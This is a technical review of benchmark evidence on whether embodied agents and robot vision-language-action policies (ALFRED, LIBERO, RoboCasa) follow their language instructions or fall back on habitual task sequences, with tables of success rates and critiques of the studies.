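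The E2 numbers also conflict with earlier measurements of two of the same models, which showed much larger drops. With only the goal sentence, Seq2Seq completed 0.1% of seen validation tasks for Shridhar and colleagues and 3.6% for Akula and colleagues, or about one episode compared with thirty. *FILM* (Min, Chaplot and colleagues, 2021) lists Zhang and Chai's test results for HiTuT as 21.3% with all the text and 13.6% with the goal sentence alone in seen rooms, and 13.9% and 11.1% in unseen rooms. Those are losses of about a third and a fifth, compared with less than a tenth in E2.

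The HiTuT figures come from the test set and E2's from the validation set, so some difference is expected, but the Seq2Seq figures come from the same validation split. Akula and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, which might be due to differences in how the two groups trained the models. Until someone explains it, the near-zero effect of removing the steps is less certain than it appears in the table.

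### Agents that build a map

The six models in E1 and E2 choose actions from images and text without building a map of the room. Akula and colleagues excluded agents that build maps, but noted that some designers of such agents had reported little difference when they removed the steps.

The results for FILM support this. FILM's language module first classifies the instruction as one of seven task types and identifies the object and the destination. FILM then fills in a template that the researchers wrote by hand. For a cleaning task, the template tells the agent to pick up the object, put it in the sink, turn the tap on and then off, pick the object up again, and put it at the destination. As the agent moves, FILM builds a top-down map of the room, predicts where an object it hasn't found is likely to be, and plans a path there.

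With the goal sentence alone, FILM completed 25.8% of test tasks in seen rooms and 24.5% in unseen rooms. Adding the step-by-step instructions raised these to 27.7% and 26.5%. On the validation sets, the gain was only about half a percentage point. The gains are small partly because FILM passes the step text only to its language module, where it can help identify the task or the object, so a phrase like "turn left at the fridge" cannot reach the path planner.

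FILM shows that an agent can depend on language while gaining little from the step-by-step instructions. It takes its whole plan from the goal sentence, and Min and colleagues attribute 18.5% of its failures in seen rooms and 24.5% in unseen rooms to misreading the instruction. The steps add little because the template already contains their usual order and the map helps FILM find the objects.

*A Persistent Spatial Semantic Representation for High-level Natural Language Instruction Execution* (2021) introduces HLSM, a second map-based agent, which uses only the goal sentence in both training and evaluation. According to Min and colleagues, HLSM still completed 16.3% of test tasks in unseen rooms, more than HiTuT did with all the text. An agent evidently doesn't need step-by-step instructions to do well by the standards of that period. However, the paper doesn't compare HLSM with and without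 those instructions, so it doesn't show how much they would have helped.

### Vision-only policies on LIBERO

None of the ALFRED models did well without any text at all. Some vision-language-action models do.

*When Vision Overrides Language* reports how three released models, already trained on LIBERO, performed without the language input. Lian and colleagues instead trained a policy from scratch without text. Their policy connects Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, to an action network like GR00T's. Each cell in the table gives the percent success rate with the instruction, then without it.

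| Model | When the text disappears | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | At test time | 97.6 → 83.2 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 94.5 → 85.0 | 97.9 → 10.0 |
| π0 | At test time | 96.8 → 28.0 | 98.8 → 26.8 | 85.2 → 15.6 | 95.8 → 3.4 |
| π0.5 | At test time | 98.8 → 68.2 | 98.2 → 56.6 | 92.4 → 71.6 | 98.0 → 10.2 |
| Qwen3-VL with GR00T-style actions | Before training | 97.8 → 90.2 | 98.8 → 99.6 | 92.0 → 86.0 | 97.4 → 9.8 |

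The last row shows that three of the four suites can be solved almost entirely from images. On LIBERO-Object, the policy that never received instructions did slightly better than the one that did. A high score on these suites is therefore no evidence that a policy understands the instruction. But this result is about the benchmark, and it doesn't show whether a policy trained with instructions uses them.

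The test-time results are more relevant for that, and they differ widely between models. OpenVLA-OFT loses nothing on LIBERO-Object when the instruction is removed, so it doesn't need whatever it learned from the text there. π0 loses almost three quarters of its successes on the same suite. *When Vision Overrides Language* describes all three models as retaining high performance without language, which is fair for OpenVLA-OFT but not for π0, whose average falls from 94.2% to 18.5%.

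The drop for π0 has at least two possible explanations. The policy may use the words of the instruction to decide what to do, or it may behave erratically when an input is unlike anything in its training, as an empty instruction is for π0 and "Turn sink" was for E.T. A large drop after deletion is therefore ambiguous, whereas an unchanged score shows that the policy could do the task without the words. To separate the two explanations for π0, one could give it a grammatical sentence with no information about the task and see whether its score recovers.

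### Why LIBERO-Goal falls to ten percent

Without text instructions, all the policies fail on LIBERO-Goal because its ten tasks begin from the same view, which limits average success to 10%. A policy would reach 10% if it performed flawlessly and either always put the bowl on the stove or chose among the ten tasks at random.

Three of the four policies score within a fraction of a point of this 10% ceiling. They apparently still complete one of the familiar tasks most of the time, though seldom the one the test calls for. π0 scores only 3.4%. If it spreads its choices evenly or sticks to one task it does well, choosing the wrong task can't explain a score that far below 10%. π0 therefore probably fails to complete many of the tasks it starts, which makes it more likely that the empty instruction disrupts its movements as well as leaving out the goal.

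With the instruction restored, the same policies succeed in 96% to 98% of trials on LIBERO-Goal. The released OpenVLA-OFT model was trained on all four suites together, so the same weights can succeed without the text on LIBERO-Object but depend on it completely on LIBERO-Goal. Whether the model is insensitive to language therefore depends on the scene. Even the high score on LIBERO-Goal is limited evidence that a policy understands language, because the policy needs only to distinguish ten known sentences and could do so by matching each one to a memorised movement.

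A third set of results conflicts with these. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction at test time on all four suites. They too found that it did about as well as before on LIBERO-Object, but the only marked drop they report is on LIBERO-Long, which they attribute to long tasks requiring more guidance. *When Vision Overrides Language* reports that the same model lost less than ten points on Long and nearly all of its success rate on Goal. The collapse on Goal is also what one would expect from the suite's design. A mislabelled suite or a leftover clue in the supposedly blank input could explain the difference, but Fei and colleagues give no details that would show whether either occurred.

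The researchers tested a blank instruction because rewording the instructions had hurt OpenVLA-OFT less than they expected. They considered three explanations: the model might understand language well enough to cope with new wording, it might look only for keywords, or it might ignore the text. They thought the keyword explanation unlikely because some of their rewrites replaced the keywords too, including one that described a plate as a "flat surface used for holding food". The blank-instruction result supported the third explanation, and they concluded that the model behaves more like a policy without language.

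Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate across LIBERO from 97.1% to 81.5%, and π0's from 94.2% to 61.0%. Rewording could not have hurt a policy that ignored the text, so the conclusion that policies ignore instructions does not hold in general.

### Other tests of training without text

Lian and colleagues ran two more experiments with policies trained without instructions. One used RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, with 24 tasks in which a humanoid robot picks up and places objects. The policy trained without instructions succeeded in about 45% of trials and the ordinary policy in 47.8%. With 50 trials per task, a gap of this size could be due to chance. Lian and colleagues say the results are similar because the test scenes and tasks closely resemble those in training, so the picture nearly determines the action.

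The averages do not show how much the results differ between tasks. Moving an object from a plate to a bowl succeeded in 60% of trials with text and 26% without. Putting a bottle in a cabinet and closing it succeeded in 46% with text and 70% without. Fifty trials is a small sample, but differences of 34 and 24 points are hard to dismiss. Because the two policies do well on different tasks, their similar averages do not show that the ordinary policy has learned the same rule as the one without text.

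In the other experiment, Lian and colleagues trained policies on two large collections of real robot recordings, BridgeData V2 and Fractal, and tested them in SimplerEnv, a set of simulated scenes that look different from the recordings. The policy without text reached a training loss of 0.13, against 0.08 for the ordinary policy, but almost never succeeded in SimplerEnv. They call this the key evidence for a vision shortcut, because a policy that fitted its training data reasonably well without language failed once the scenes changed.

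The result shows that a policy with no access to instructions can fit the recordings and still be useless elsewhere. But it also suggests that ordinary policies don't work this way. The same architecture trained with text succeeded in 55.2% of trials in SimplerEnv, so it can't have been relying on the same vision-only rule. The losses are also less similar than they seem, since 0.13 is more than 60% higher than 0.08.

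### What a policy does when it hears nothing

*When Vision Overrides Language* plots where π0.5's gripper closed in 50 trials on pick-and-place tasks, which shows more about the policy's behavior than success rates alone. With the usual instruction, the grasps cluster tightly around the object from the training task. Most grasps are still around that object when the instruction is empty, because the policy falls back on the task it was trained on in that scene.

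An agent that keeps its score when text is removed may have stopped using the text in that scene, in which case it will do the usual chore regardless of what the user says. Or it may obey any clear request and do the usual chore only when it receives none. OpenVLA-OFT's unchanged result on LIBERO-Object is compatible with either explanation, and so is the good performance of ALFRED agents without step-by-step instructions.

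To separate them, researchers have to ask the agent for something else that is possible in the same room, as in the LIBERO-CF tests, or for a sequence of steps it has never practised, as in ALFRED-L. Deleting more text or running more trials would not help, because an agent cannot disobey a blank instruction.

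## Test splits with task structures absent from training

ALFRED tests agents in rooms they have never seen, but every evaluation episode follows a sequence of subgoals that also occurs in training (Corona, Fried and colleagues, 2020, *Modular Networks for Compositional Instruction Following*). For example, a training episode and a test episode may both consist of going to an object, picking it up, going somewhere else and putting it down, and differ only in the room, the wording and the individual movements. Success in unseen rooms is nevertheless the main measure for ranking agents on ALFRED, according to *One Step at a Time* (2022).

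Researchers can test whether an agent follows a habitual order of steps by removing some task types from the training data and then testing the agent on them, as Corona and colleagues did. Another way is to leave the training data unchanged and write new instructions for the test, as Akula and colleagues did.

### Withholding two of ALFRED's seven task types

Corona and colleagues removed two task types from training. In Pick Two & Place, the agent delivers one object and then fetches a second of the same kind. In Stack & Place, it puts one object into another and carries both to a destination. Both task types consist of subgoals that the agent practises in other tasks, typically in a different order.

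The comparison is between a monolithic agent and a modular one. The monolithic agent is the Seq2Seq baseline, which uses a single network for everything. The modular agent has eight copies of that network, one for each type of subgoal, such as going somewhere, picking up an object or cleaning it. Each copy starts from the monolithic agent's weights and then trains further on its own type. A separate controller identifies the subgoals from the step-by-step instructions and runs the matching modules in order. Neither agent receives the goal sentence.

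The controller labels each word of the instructions with a subgoal type. For words x₁ to x_N and labels s₁ to s_N, it computes

p(s | x) ∝ exp Σₙ [U(sₙ) + B(sₙ₋₁, sₙ)]

Here U(sₙ) scores how well a label fits the nth word in its context, and B scores how readily one label follows another. The controller chooses the most probable labelling of the whole text. It learns B from the training sequences, so it could learn the habitual order too, although strong evidence from the words can outweigh B.

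On validation data, the controller predicted the entire sequence of subgoals correctly for 96% of instructions. This shows that the order of steps is easy to recover from ALFRED's text. Corona and colleagues do not give a separate figure for the withheld task types, however, so the controller may be less accurate on new sequences.

Carrying out the steps was much harder. The table gives success rates in percent for single subgoals, with the agent starting each one from the expert's position. The scores include a penalty for detours.

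| Test episodes | Pick up: monolithic | Pick up: modular | Put down: monolithic | Put down: modular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, seen rooms | 37 | 41 | 81 | 80 |
| Standard, unseen rooms | 25 | 28 | 48 | 55 |
| Pick Two & Place, seen rooms | 21 | 35 | 48 | 63 |
| Pick Two & Place, unseen rooms | 12 | 25 | 14 | 33 |
| Stack & Place, seen rooms | 15 | 27 | 54 | 58 |
| Stack & Place, unseen rooms | 7 | 16 | 25 | 28 |

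The modular agent handled objects better than the monolithic agent in the withheld tasks, but with three training runs per agent, only its two gains on Pick Two & Place in unseen rooms are significant at the 5% level. It was no better at walking on any of these splits. The monolithic agent's success at going to a place in seen rooms fell from 52% on the standard tasks to 18% on Pick Two & Place and 28% on Stack & Place.

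On full episodes in seen rooms, the monolithic agent completed 10.9% of the subgoals in standard tasks and 1.3% in each of the withheld task types. The modular agent completed 9.1% and 1.5%, respectively. When both the task type and the room were new, neither agent completed any subgoals.

A habitual order of steps does not explain a drop this large. The first four subgoals of Pick Two & Place make up the whole of Pick & Place, which stayed in the training data. An agent that followed the familiar order would deliver the first object and stop, so it should still complete about half as many subgoals as usual, or around 5%. The agents must have failed before that point. The longer instructions may have confused them from the start, and removing two task types also left them with fewer demonstrations. The retrained agents' scores on the five remaining task types would show how much the loss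 of data matters, but Corona and colleagues do not report them.

### How ALFRED-L rewrites a task

Akula and colleagues avoided that complication by testing agents trained on all seven task types. They built ALFRED-L from ALFRED's validation episodes by changing which steps the agent has to carry out. NAV-ONLY removes every instruction to handle an object and keeps the instructions to walk. REV-1 keeps the whole task and adds one instruction to walk back to an earlier place, and REV-n adds more than one.

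One of their examples has the goal "Clean a knife and put it back onto the counter." The table lists its steps in paraphrase and marks which ones the agent receives.

| Step | Original | NAV-ONLY | REV-1 | REV-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coffee maker, then to the dishwasher | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pick up the knife | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Turn around and go to the sink | yes | yes | yes | yes |
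| Rinse the knife and pick it up again | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Turn around and face the dishwasher | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Put the knife on the plate | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Walk back to the sink | no | no | yes | yes |
| Move to the dishwasher | no | no | no | yes |

The researchers produced each return route by playing the expert's walk backwards. They turned the agent around with two right turns, reversed the order of the movements, swapped left turns with right turns and looking up with looking down, and skipped actions on objects. They then rendered new images along the route.

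They wrote the return instructions themselves, using only words from ALFRED's training text, where "back" occurs about 9,800 times and "walk back" about 1,580 times. Returning to an earlier place is also familiar. In the rag task described earlier, the agent washes the rag at the sink and then goes back to the rack. REV-1 is new in that the agent walks back after the last object is in place and has nothing left to do when it arrives.

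The splits are these, with the average number of subgoals worked out from the totals that Akula and colleagues report:

| Split | Demonstrations | Annotated episodes | Subgoals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED validation | 506 | 1,641 | 6.5 |
| NAV-ONLY | 506 | 1,641 | 3.1 |
| REV-1 | 375 | 1,219 | 7.5 |
| REV-n | 143 | 466 | 9.9 |

The REV splits are smaller partly because the researchers deleted episodes with unclear return instructions. Each remaining demonstration keeps its three or more crowd-written instructions, but they all share a single wording of the return. A misleading wording affects every version of the episode, so the 1,219 episodes in REV-1 are less independent than they seem.

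In NAV-ONLY, the agent succeeds if its final position is within 1.25 metres, or five steps, of the expert's destination. In the REV splits, it must also have completed the original task with the objects.

### Results on ALFRED-L

These are the percentages of tasks completed, in seen rooms and then in unseen rooms:

| Split | E.T. | E.T. without pretraining | E.T.+Synth | HiTuT | MOCA | Seq2Seq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
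| ALFRED | 31.5 / 2.7 | 26.2 / 2.1 | 44.7 / 6.5 | 25.2 / 12.4 | 19.1 / 3.7 | 3.7 / 0.0 |
| NAV-ONLY | 39.9 / 11.2 | 38.1 / 8.7 | 51.3 / 19.6 | 35.6 / 20.2 | 20.6 / 4.5 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| REV-1 | 2.6 / 0.5 | 2.1 / 0.5 | 9.2 / 2.3 | 2.4 / 2.0 | 0.5 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| REV-n | 2.1 / 0.0 | 1.8 / 0.0 | 7.8 / 1.9 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Akula and colleagues summarise these results as a relative rise in success of up to just over 30% on NAV-ONLY and a relative drop of up to 91% on the REV splits. Some results exceed these maximums. In unseen rooms, E.T. succeeds about four times as often on NAV-ONLY as on the original tasks, and MOCA's success rate falls to zero on REV-n.

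REV-1 contains the original task plus one more walk, so an agent can't pass it without also doing the original task. It therefore helps to express REV success as a share of original success:

| Model | NAV-ONLY, change in seen / unseen rooms | REV-1 as a share of original success, seen / unseen | REV-n as a share of original success, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| E.T. | +27% / +315% | 8% / 19% | 7% / 0% |
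| E.T. without pretraining | +45% / +314% | 8% / 24% | 7% / 0% |
| E.T.+Synth | +15% / +202% | 21% / 35% | 17% / 29% |
| HiTuT | +41% / +63% | 10% / 16% | 7% / 5% |
| MOCA | +8% / +22% | 3% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Seq2Seq | +5% / none to compare | 0% / none to compare | 0% / none to compare |

These shares are approximate, because the REV splits leave out some of the original episodes and Akula and colleagues do not give the original success rate on the ones they kept. The shares for unseen rooms are also based on very few successes. If about half of the REV-1 episodes are in unseen rooms, E.T.'s 0.5% amounts to three successful episodes.

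### What NAV-ONLY measures

Akula and colleagues suggest two reasons for the higher scores on NAV-ONLY: the agents can use remembered positions of objects, and they no longer have to outline objects to handle them. Memory of positions can't explain the rise in unseen rooms, where scores rise most in relative terms, but the lack of object handling probably can. In seen rooms, E.T.+Synth succeeds in 80.0% of individual walks that start from the expert's position. A NAV-ONLY episode has about three walks, and an agent that succeeds at that rate on each walk would complete all three 51% of the time (0.80³), which is almost exactly E.T.+Synth's actual score of 51.3%. The same calculation for unseen rooms gives 13%, while the actual score is 19.6%.

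But a high score on NAV-ONLY doesn't show that the agent noticed the missing steps. Only the final position counts, so an agent would pass if it washed the knife anyway and put it on the plate, or if it skipped the sink and went straight to the last destination. Washing the knife would even be reasonable if the agent also received the original goal sentence, which Akula and colleagues print unchanged above the rewritten steps. If the score penalised touching objects, NAV-ONLY would better test whether agents habitually handle something after each walk.

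### Why the returns fail

The REV results are more damaging. Akula and colleagues conclude that the agents never walk back, and that their few successes come from episodes where the original task happens to end within five steps of where they should return. When the researchers reduced the tolerance from 1.25 to 0.5 metres, every model's score on both REV splits fell to zero.

The knife example shows how such an overlap can arise. After putting the knife down by the dishwasher, the agent should walk to the sink and then, in REV-n, back to the dishwasher. An agent that ignored both instructions would already be near where it should end up.

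The shares in the table fit this explanation. An agent that always did the original task and then stopped would pass only where the two end points are close together, so the share of successes it keeps should depend mostly on the episodes rather than the agent. In seen rooms, E.T., E.T. without pretraining and HiTuT all keep between 8% and 10% of their successes on REV-1 and 7% on REV-n. E.T.+Synth keeps about twice that share, but it also drops to zero at the stricter tolerance.

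The stricter tolerance is less conclusive by itself. In ordinary ALFRED episodes, an agent only has to get close enough to an object to handle it, not stop within two steps of the expert's position. Akula and colleagues do not report NAV-ONLY scores at 0.5 metres. If those scores also collapsed, the zeros on the REV splits would reflect imprecise stopping as well as failure to return.

Even with the generous tolerance, agents lose around 90% of their successes when the instructions add one familiar kind of step. Akula and colleagues attribute this to agents overfitting to ALFRED's task structures and ignoring details in the instructions, but there are several other possible explanations.

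Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail, but REV-1 adds only one walk. E.T.+Synth completes 44.7% of the original tasks in seen rooms. If it managed the extra walk as often as an ordinary one, it would complete about 0.80 × 44.7%, or 36%, of the REV-1 tasks, but it completes 9.2%. The limit of 1,000 steps is also far above the 50 or so actions in a typical demonstration. In unseen rooms, the same calculation gives 3.3% and the actual score is 2.3%, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. The evidence that the agents fail for reasons other than episode length therefore comes mainly from seen rooms.

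In every training episode, the expert chooses Stop once the last object is in place. An agent that learns this habit may understand "walk back to the sink" in the middle of a task but stop before it reaches that instruction at the end. Such an agent relies on task structure, but more narrowly than one that ignores the details of the text. Early stopping can also have other causes. *AgentSpec* (2026) describes a more recent ALFRED agent that put bread in the fridge to cool it, lost track of what it had done, and declared the task complete with the bread still inside. When given a memory that explicitly recorded each change, the agent took the bread out and carried it towards the counter.

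Only the step-by-step instructions mention the return. If the agents also received the unchanged goal sentence, as the examples suggest, they had a complete description of the original task and a list of steps that went beyond it. E2 had already shown that these models can do nearly as well with the goal sentence alone. HiTuT in particular has little chance of passing because it doesn't use the step-by-step instructions to choose its next subgoal, so it has no cue to return after placing the last object. This failure follows from its design, and better training on the same seven task structures would not fix it.

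One possible explanation is weak memory for places. To go back to the sink, the agent has to remember where it was or find it again. Seq2Seq and MOCA compress everything they have seen into a recurrent memory and may have lost the location. E.T. has access to every image since the episode began, but it does no better than HiTuT. E.T.'s failure weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because an agent that has the images may still be unable to work out a route from them.

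A record of what the agents did after they placed the last object would help separate these explanations. If they stopped immediately, poor memory for places can't be the main cause. If they set off and ended up somewhere else, they registered the extra instruction but failed to carry it out. Akula and colleagues could also have put the detour in the middle of the task, where a habit of stopping would not interfere.

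Hiding different proportions of the directional and spatial words during training showed no clear effect on the agents' performance on the seen ALFRED-L splits. For the returns, this result was nearly inevitable, because most of the agents had almost no successes to lose.

Akula and colleagues did not include any agents that build maps, which would seem to be the natural test of the memory explanation. FILM's map should let it locate the sink a second time, but its cleaning template ends when the object is at its destination, so it would fail REV-1 even with a perfect map. HLSM receives only the goal sentence, so it would have no information about the return. The designers of both agents built in the habitual order, so testing them would reveal more about the templates and inputs than about what imitation learning does.

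### New sequences for newer robot policies

Vision-language-action models perform much better on their training tasks than the ALFRED agents did, and they usually have no Stop action. Researchers end a trial when the task is complete or time runs out. If these models also fail on new sequences, a learned tendency to stop can't be the reason.

*RoboHiMan* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent counterpart to withholding task types. Its simulated tasks include ten short ones, such as opening a drawer or taking something out of it, and twelve long ones that combine them, such as taking a box out of a drawer and putting it in a cupboard. The researchers trained four policies, including π0 and π0.5, on the short tasks and tested them on the long ones. Given only the full instruction, the policies almost never succeeded. Adding demonstrations of four of the twelve long tasks barely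 helped.

They then added a planner, a simple program that gives the policy one short instruction at a time and moves on to the next when the gripper's contact with an object changes. With the planner, RVT-2, a policy that uses 3D information about the scene, completed 28% of the long tasks after training only on short ones. On a real robot, π0.5 completed 17.5% of the long tasks without a planner and 47.5% with one that supplied the next human-written instruction whenever the arm came to rest.

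So the policies had learned many of the movements they needed, but couldn't combine them from a single instruction. The planner removes the difficulty being tested by replacing one long unfamiliar request with a series of short familiar ones, without teaching the policies to combine movements. The results also mix two kinds of novelty, task structure and instruction length, because a policy trained only on short tasks has never seen a long instruction.

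Chen and colleagues also trained a vision-language model on the short tasks to act as the planner. It predicted the correct next step in only 15% of cases on the long tasks, and RVT-2 completed none of them with this planner. Corona's controller was far better at recovering the order of steps, but its task was easier because ALFRED's text lists every step, whereas the vision-language model had to infer the steps from an overall request and the current image.

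In *RoboCasa365*, Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more varied test in simulated kitchens. They trained policies on 300 tasks, 65 of them single skills and 235 composites of several skills, with 100 human demonstrations per task. They then tested the policies on 16 composites from the training set and 16 of similar difficulty that they had held out. Both tests used kitchens from the training set, so the benchmark changes the task but keeps the rooms familiar, the reverse of ALFRED.

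| Policy | Single skills | Composites in training | Withheld composites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 15.7 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| π0 | 36.3 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| π0.5 | 39.6 | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 43.0 | 9.6 | 4.4 |

The success rates of the three vision-language-action models fall by between half and almost nine tenths from practised to withheld composites. But the models rarely complete even the practised composites, so most of the difficulty lies in doing several things in a row. Diffusion Policy, which doesn't start from a vision-language model, scores higher on the withheld composites than on the practised ones, which shows how noisy rates this low can be. The two sets also involve different activities, and researchers can't match their difficulty exactly. Progress since then has been modest. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) lists an overall success rate of 23.6% across all 50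 test tasks, compared with 20.0% for GR00T N1.5. It also lists no successes for its own model in 30 attempts at ArrangeTea, one of the withheld composites.

In a test closer to the REV tests, Xu and colleagues gave π0.5 two familiar tasks in a single prompt, such as putting a tea bag in a box and then doing something else. The policy succeeded at each task more than 80% of the time when it received them separately. With both in one prompt, it typically kept trying to put all the target objects in the box and never moved on to the second task. An ALFRED agent may instead stop when it reaches the end of its usual task. Xu and colleagues' own policy, APT, was trained differently on similar data and usually moved on to the second task, so the demonstrations alone don't determine whether a policy can chain tasks.

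### New pairings in a familiar order

Most recent tests of "compositional generalisation" in these models keep the order of steps and change which objects go together. An agent that always picks something up and then puts it down can pass them without learning any new sequence, provided it uses the nouns in the instruction. These tests are therefore of little use for detecting the habit that ALFRED-L targets, but they show whether the policy uses the instruction to choose the objects for its usual sequence.

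In *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026), a table holds four coloured cubes and four plates in the same colours. In the demonstrations, the robot puts each cube on the plate of its own colour. The test uses the twelve mixed pairings, such as the yellow cube on the green plate. After ordinary fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded in 100% of trials on the practised pairings and 8.4% on the mixed ones. π0 scored 100% and 2.8%, and GR00T N1.7 scored 98.8% and 1.1%. When the task included a third step, pressing a coloured button, all three models scored about 1% or less on new combinations.

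In the demonstrations, the plate named in the instruction always matches the cube's colour, so a policy can learn to match colours and use the text only to choose the cube. When Yang and colleagues tested a policy trained with ordinary fine-tuning on a real robot, it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with colour pairings from training and 9 of 60 with new ones. In one trial they show, the robot was asked to put the blue cube on the green plate, but it picked up the blue cube and put it on the blue plate. Calling this policy insensitive to language would overlook that it followed the instruction when choosing the cube.

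Yang and colleagues also got a much better result from the same demonstrations when they fine-tuned π0.5's vision-language model through a small set of added weights instead of changing all of it. Success on the mixed pairings rose from 8.4% to 46.3%, with no loss on the practised ones. This supports the earlier point that a policy can learn the shortcut from the training data but doesn't have to. Only π0.5 benefited, and the other two models stayed below 3%.

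*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) recombined LIBERO tasks in a similar way. A policy that had practised putting objects A and B in a basket, and separately putting C in a basket, had to put in A and C. Ordinary π0 succeeded about 15% of the time, and enlarging the training set from 10 tasks to the full 100 did not help. A version of π0 that writes out a plan before it moves did better as the training set grew, apparently because it could break the new request into familiar steps. But, as with Corona's modular agent, it could still fail to carry out a correct plan. For example, the arm could reach for the cream cheese when the plan called for the soup.

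An agent can also learn to associate an object with the places where it appeared in training. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, trained a small vision-language-action model, SmolVLA, to grasp one of five objects on a table. Each object appeared in three of five regions during training, and the test put it in one of the other two. Success fell from 44% in familiar positions to zero in new ones. The gripper ended near the right object in all the trials with familiar positions but in only 2% of those with new ones. The model still grasped some object in 31% of the trials with new positions, compared with 57% with familiar ones, so its ability to find the target declined more than its ability to grasp.

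In *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one element of a familiar LIBERO task at a time: the object to move, its destination, the surrounding scene, or the object's type, using objects the robot had not handled in any demonstration. Five models' success rates fell from 86–98% on the original tasks to 8.5–39% on the altered ones. In eight of the altered tasks, the researchers then moved the arm to a suitable position beside the correct object and handed control back to π0.5. It grasped the object in 95.8% of trials, compared with 64.5% when it had to reach the object by itself.

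Surprisingly, all five models did better with an object they had never handled than when the instruction named a different familiar object. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 34.5% of trials with a new object, but in only 1.5% with a different familiar one. One plausible reason is that a new object can stand where the usual one stood, so the usual movement still reaches it, whereas a request for a different familiar object requires the arm to go somewhere else while the usual target is still in view.

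## Experiments that give a new instruction in a familiar scene

A robot that does its usual chore when the instruction is blank might still obey a clear request. Researchers test this by keeping a scene from the training data and asking for something else that is possible there. For example, if every demonstration at a table puts the alphabet soup in a basket, they ask for the butter instead.

The robot can then deliver the butter, deliver the soup, or do neither. An ordinary success rate counts the last two outcomes alike as failures. Lack of skill may explain a fumbled attempt at the butter, but it can't explain a successful delivery of the soup. The rate at which the robot completes the old task is therefore better evidence of habit than its failure rate on the new one.

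### Rewording a request and replacing its object

Fei and colleagues made both nuisance and counterfactual changes to LIBERO's instructions. For the nuisance changes, a language model reworded each request by adding irrelevant context such as "before turning on the burner", describing objects instead of naming them, or making the request less direct, as in "make sure the plate ends up at the front of the stove". Across ten models, rewording lowered success by an average of 25 percentage points. Moving the camera lowered it by 62 points, and only one of the seven disturbances they tried had a smaller effect than rewording.

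The average combines very different results across suites. The version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites completed 98.5% of the reworded tasks on LIBERO-Object, 92.7% on LIBERO-Spatial and 88.3% on LIBERO-Long, but only 47.6% on LIBERO-Goal. Seven of the ten models did worst on LIBERO-Goal. We would expect this if the words matter mainly where the scene doesn't determine the task. Even on LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT did far better than the 10% that a policy ignoring the text could achieve. Some of the rewordings were also harder than a plain paraphrase. Turning on the stove is a separate LIBERO-Goal task, so a phrase about the burner could lead a policy to attempt the wrong task.

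The released version of LIBERO-Plus also makes rewording look less harmful than it is relative to other disturbances. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) found that it appends technical parameters to 8,493 of its 10,030 instructions. A robot tested with a new camera angle may therefore receive a normal request followed by "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". The 1,537 instructions without these parameters are the reworded ones. Removing the parameters raised the success rates of two versions of SmolVLA by up to 51.7 points, but changed those of eight other models, including π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, by at most 8.2. *La-JEPA* (2026) likewise reports changes of at most 1.4 points for policies built on vision-language models, though one policy built on a video generator gained 19.3. The flaw therefore greatly affects a few models but has little effect on the ones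 discussed in this section.

For the counterfactual change, Fei and colleagues used LIBERO-Object and changed the target to another object in the scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, in both the instruction and the success check. Success fell to nearly zero, most sharply for OpenVLA-OFT. In nearly all the recordings they examined, the robot did the original task. When they asked for the butter, for example, it put the soup in the basket. The robot had been trained to pick up butter in another LIBERO-Object scene, though not from that spot.

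The paper concludes that almost all the models ignore their instructions. The recordings support this for LIBERO-Object, which was chosen because the mismatch between instruction and action was most pronounced there. The result is weak evidence about scenes like those of LIBERO-Goal, where unfamiliar wording cut the same model's success rate in half.

### Counting old and new tasks in LIBERO-CF

LIBERO-CF, the benchmark from *When Vision Overrides Language*, consists of 50 new tasks in LIBERO scenes. The researchers ran each model 50 times on every task. The "faithful" score counts trials in which the robot follows the instruction, and the "biased" score counts trials in which it does the task it was trained on in that scene.

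Each score has two versions. One counts completed tasks, and the other, which the researchers call grounding, counts trials in which the gripper touches the relevant object, even if the robot then fails the task. The gripper can touch both objects in one trial, so the two grounding scores can add up to more than 100%.

These are the percentages of trials in which each model completed the new task and the old one:

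| Suite | What the new instruction asks for | OpenVLA-OFT: new / old | π0: new / old | π0.5: new / old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-Spatial | An object that was only in the background before | 1.1 / 80.7 | 34.4 / 19.1 | 24.4 / 56.9 |
| CF-Object | A different object from the usual one | 0.0 / 97.6 | 0.0 / 45.0 | 5.8 / 66.8 |
| CF-Long | Several steps that involve new targets | 0.2 / 54.4 | 1.1 / 63.1 | 15.8 / 50.4 |
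| CF-OOD | An object absent from the LIBERO training data | 0.1 / 81.7 | 2.7 / 52.9 | 6.9 / 69.6 |
| Average | | 0.4 / 78.6 | 9.6 / 45.0 | 13.2 / 60.9 |

All three models complete more than 94% of ordinary LIBERO tasks, so their scores fall very far on the new tasks. In LIBERO-Object scenes, OpenVLA-OFT completes the usual task in 98.4% of trials with the usual instruction, 98.2% with no instruction, and 97.6% when the instruction names a different object. The model evidently does not obey a clear request in those scenes, which the blank-instruction test could not establish.

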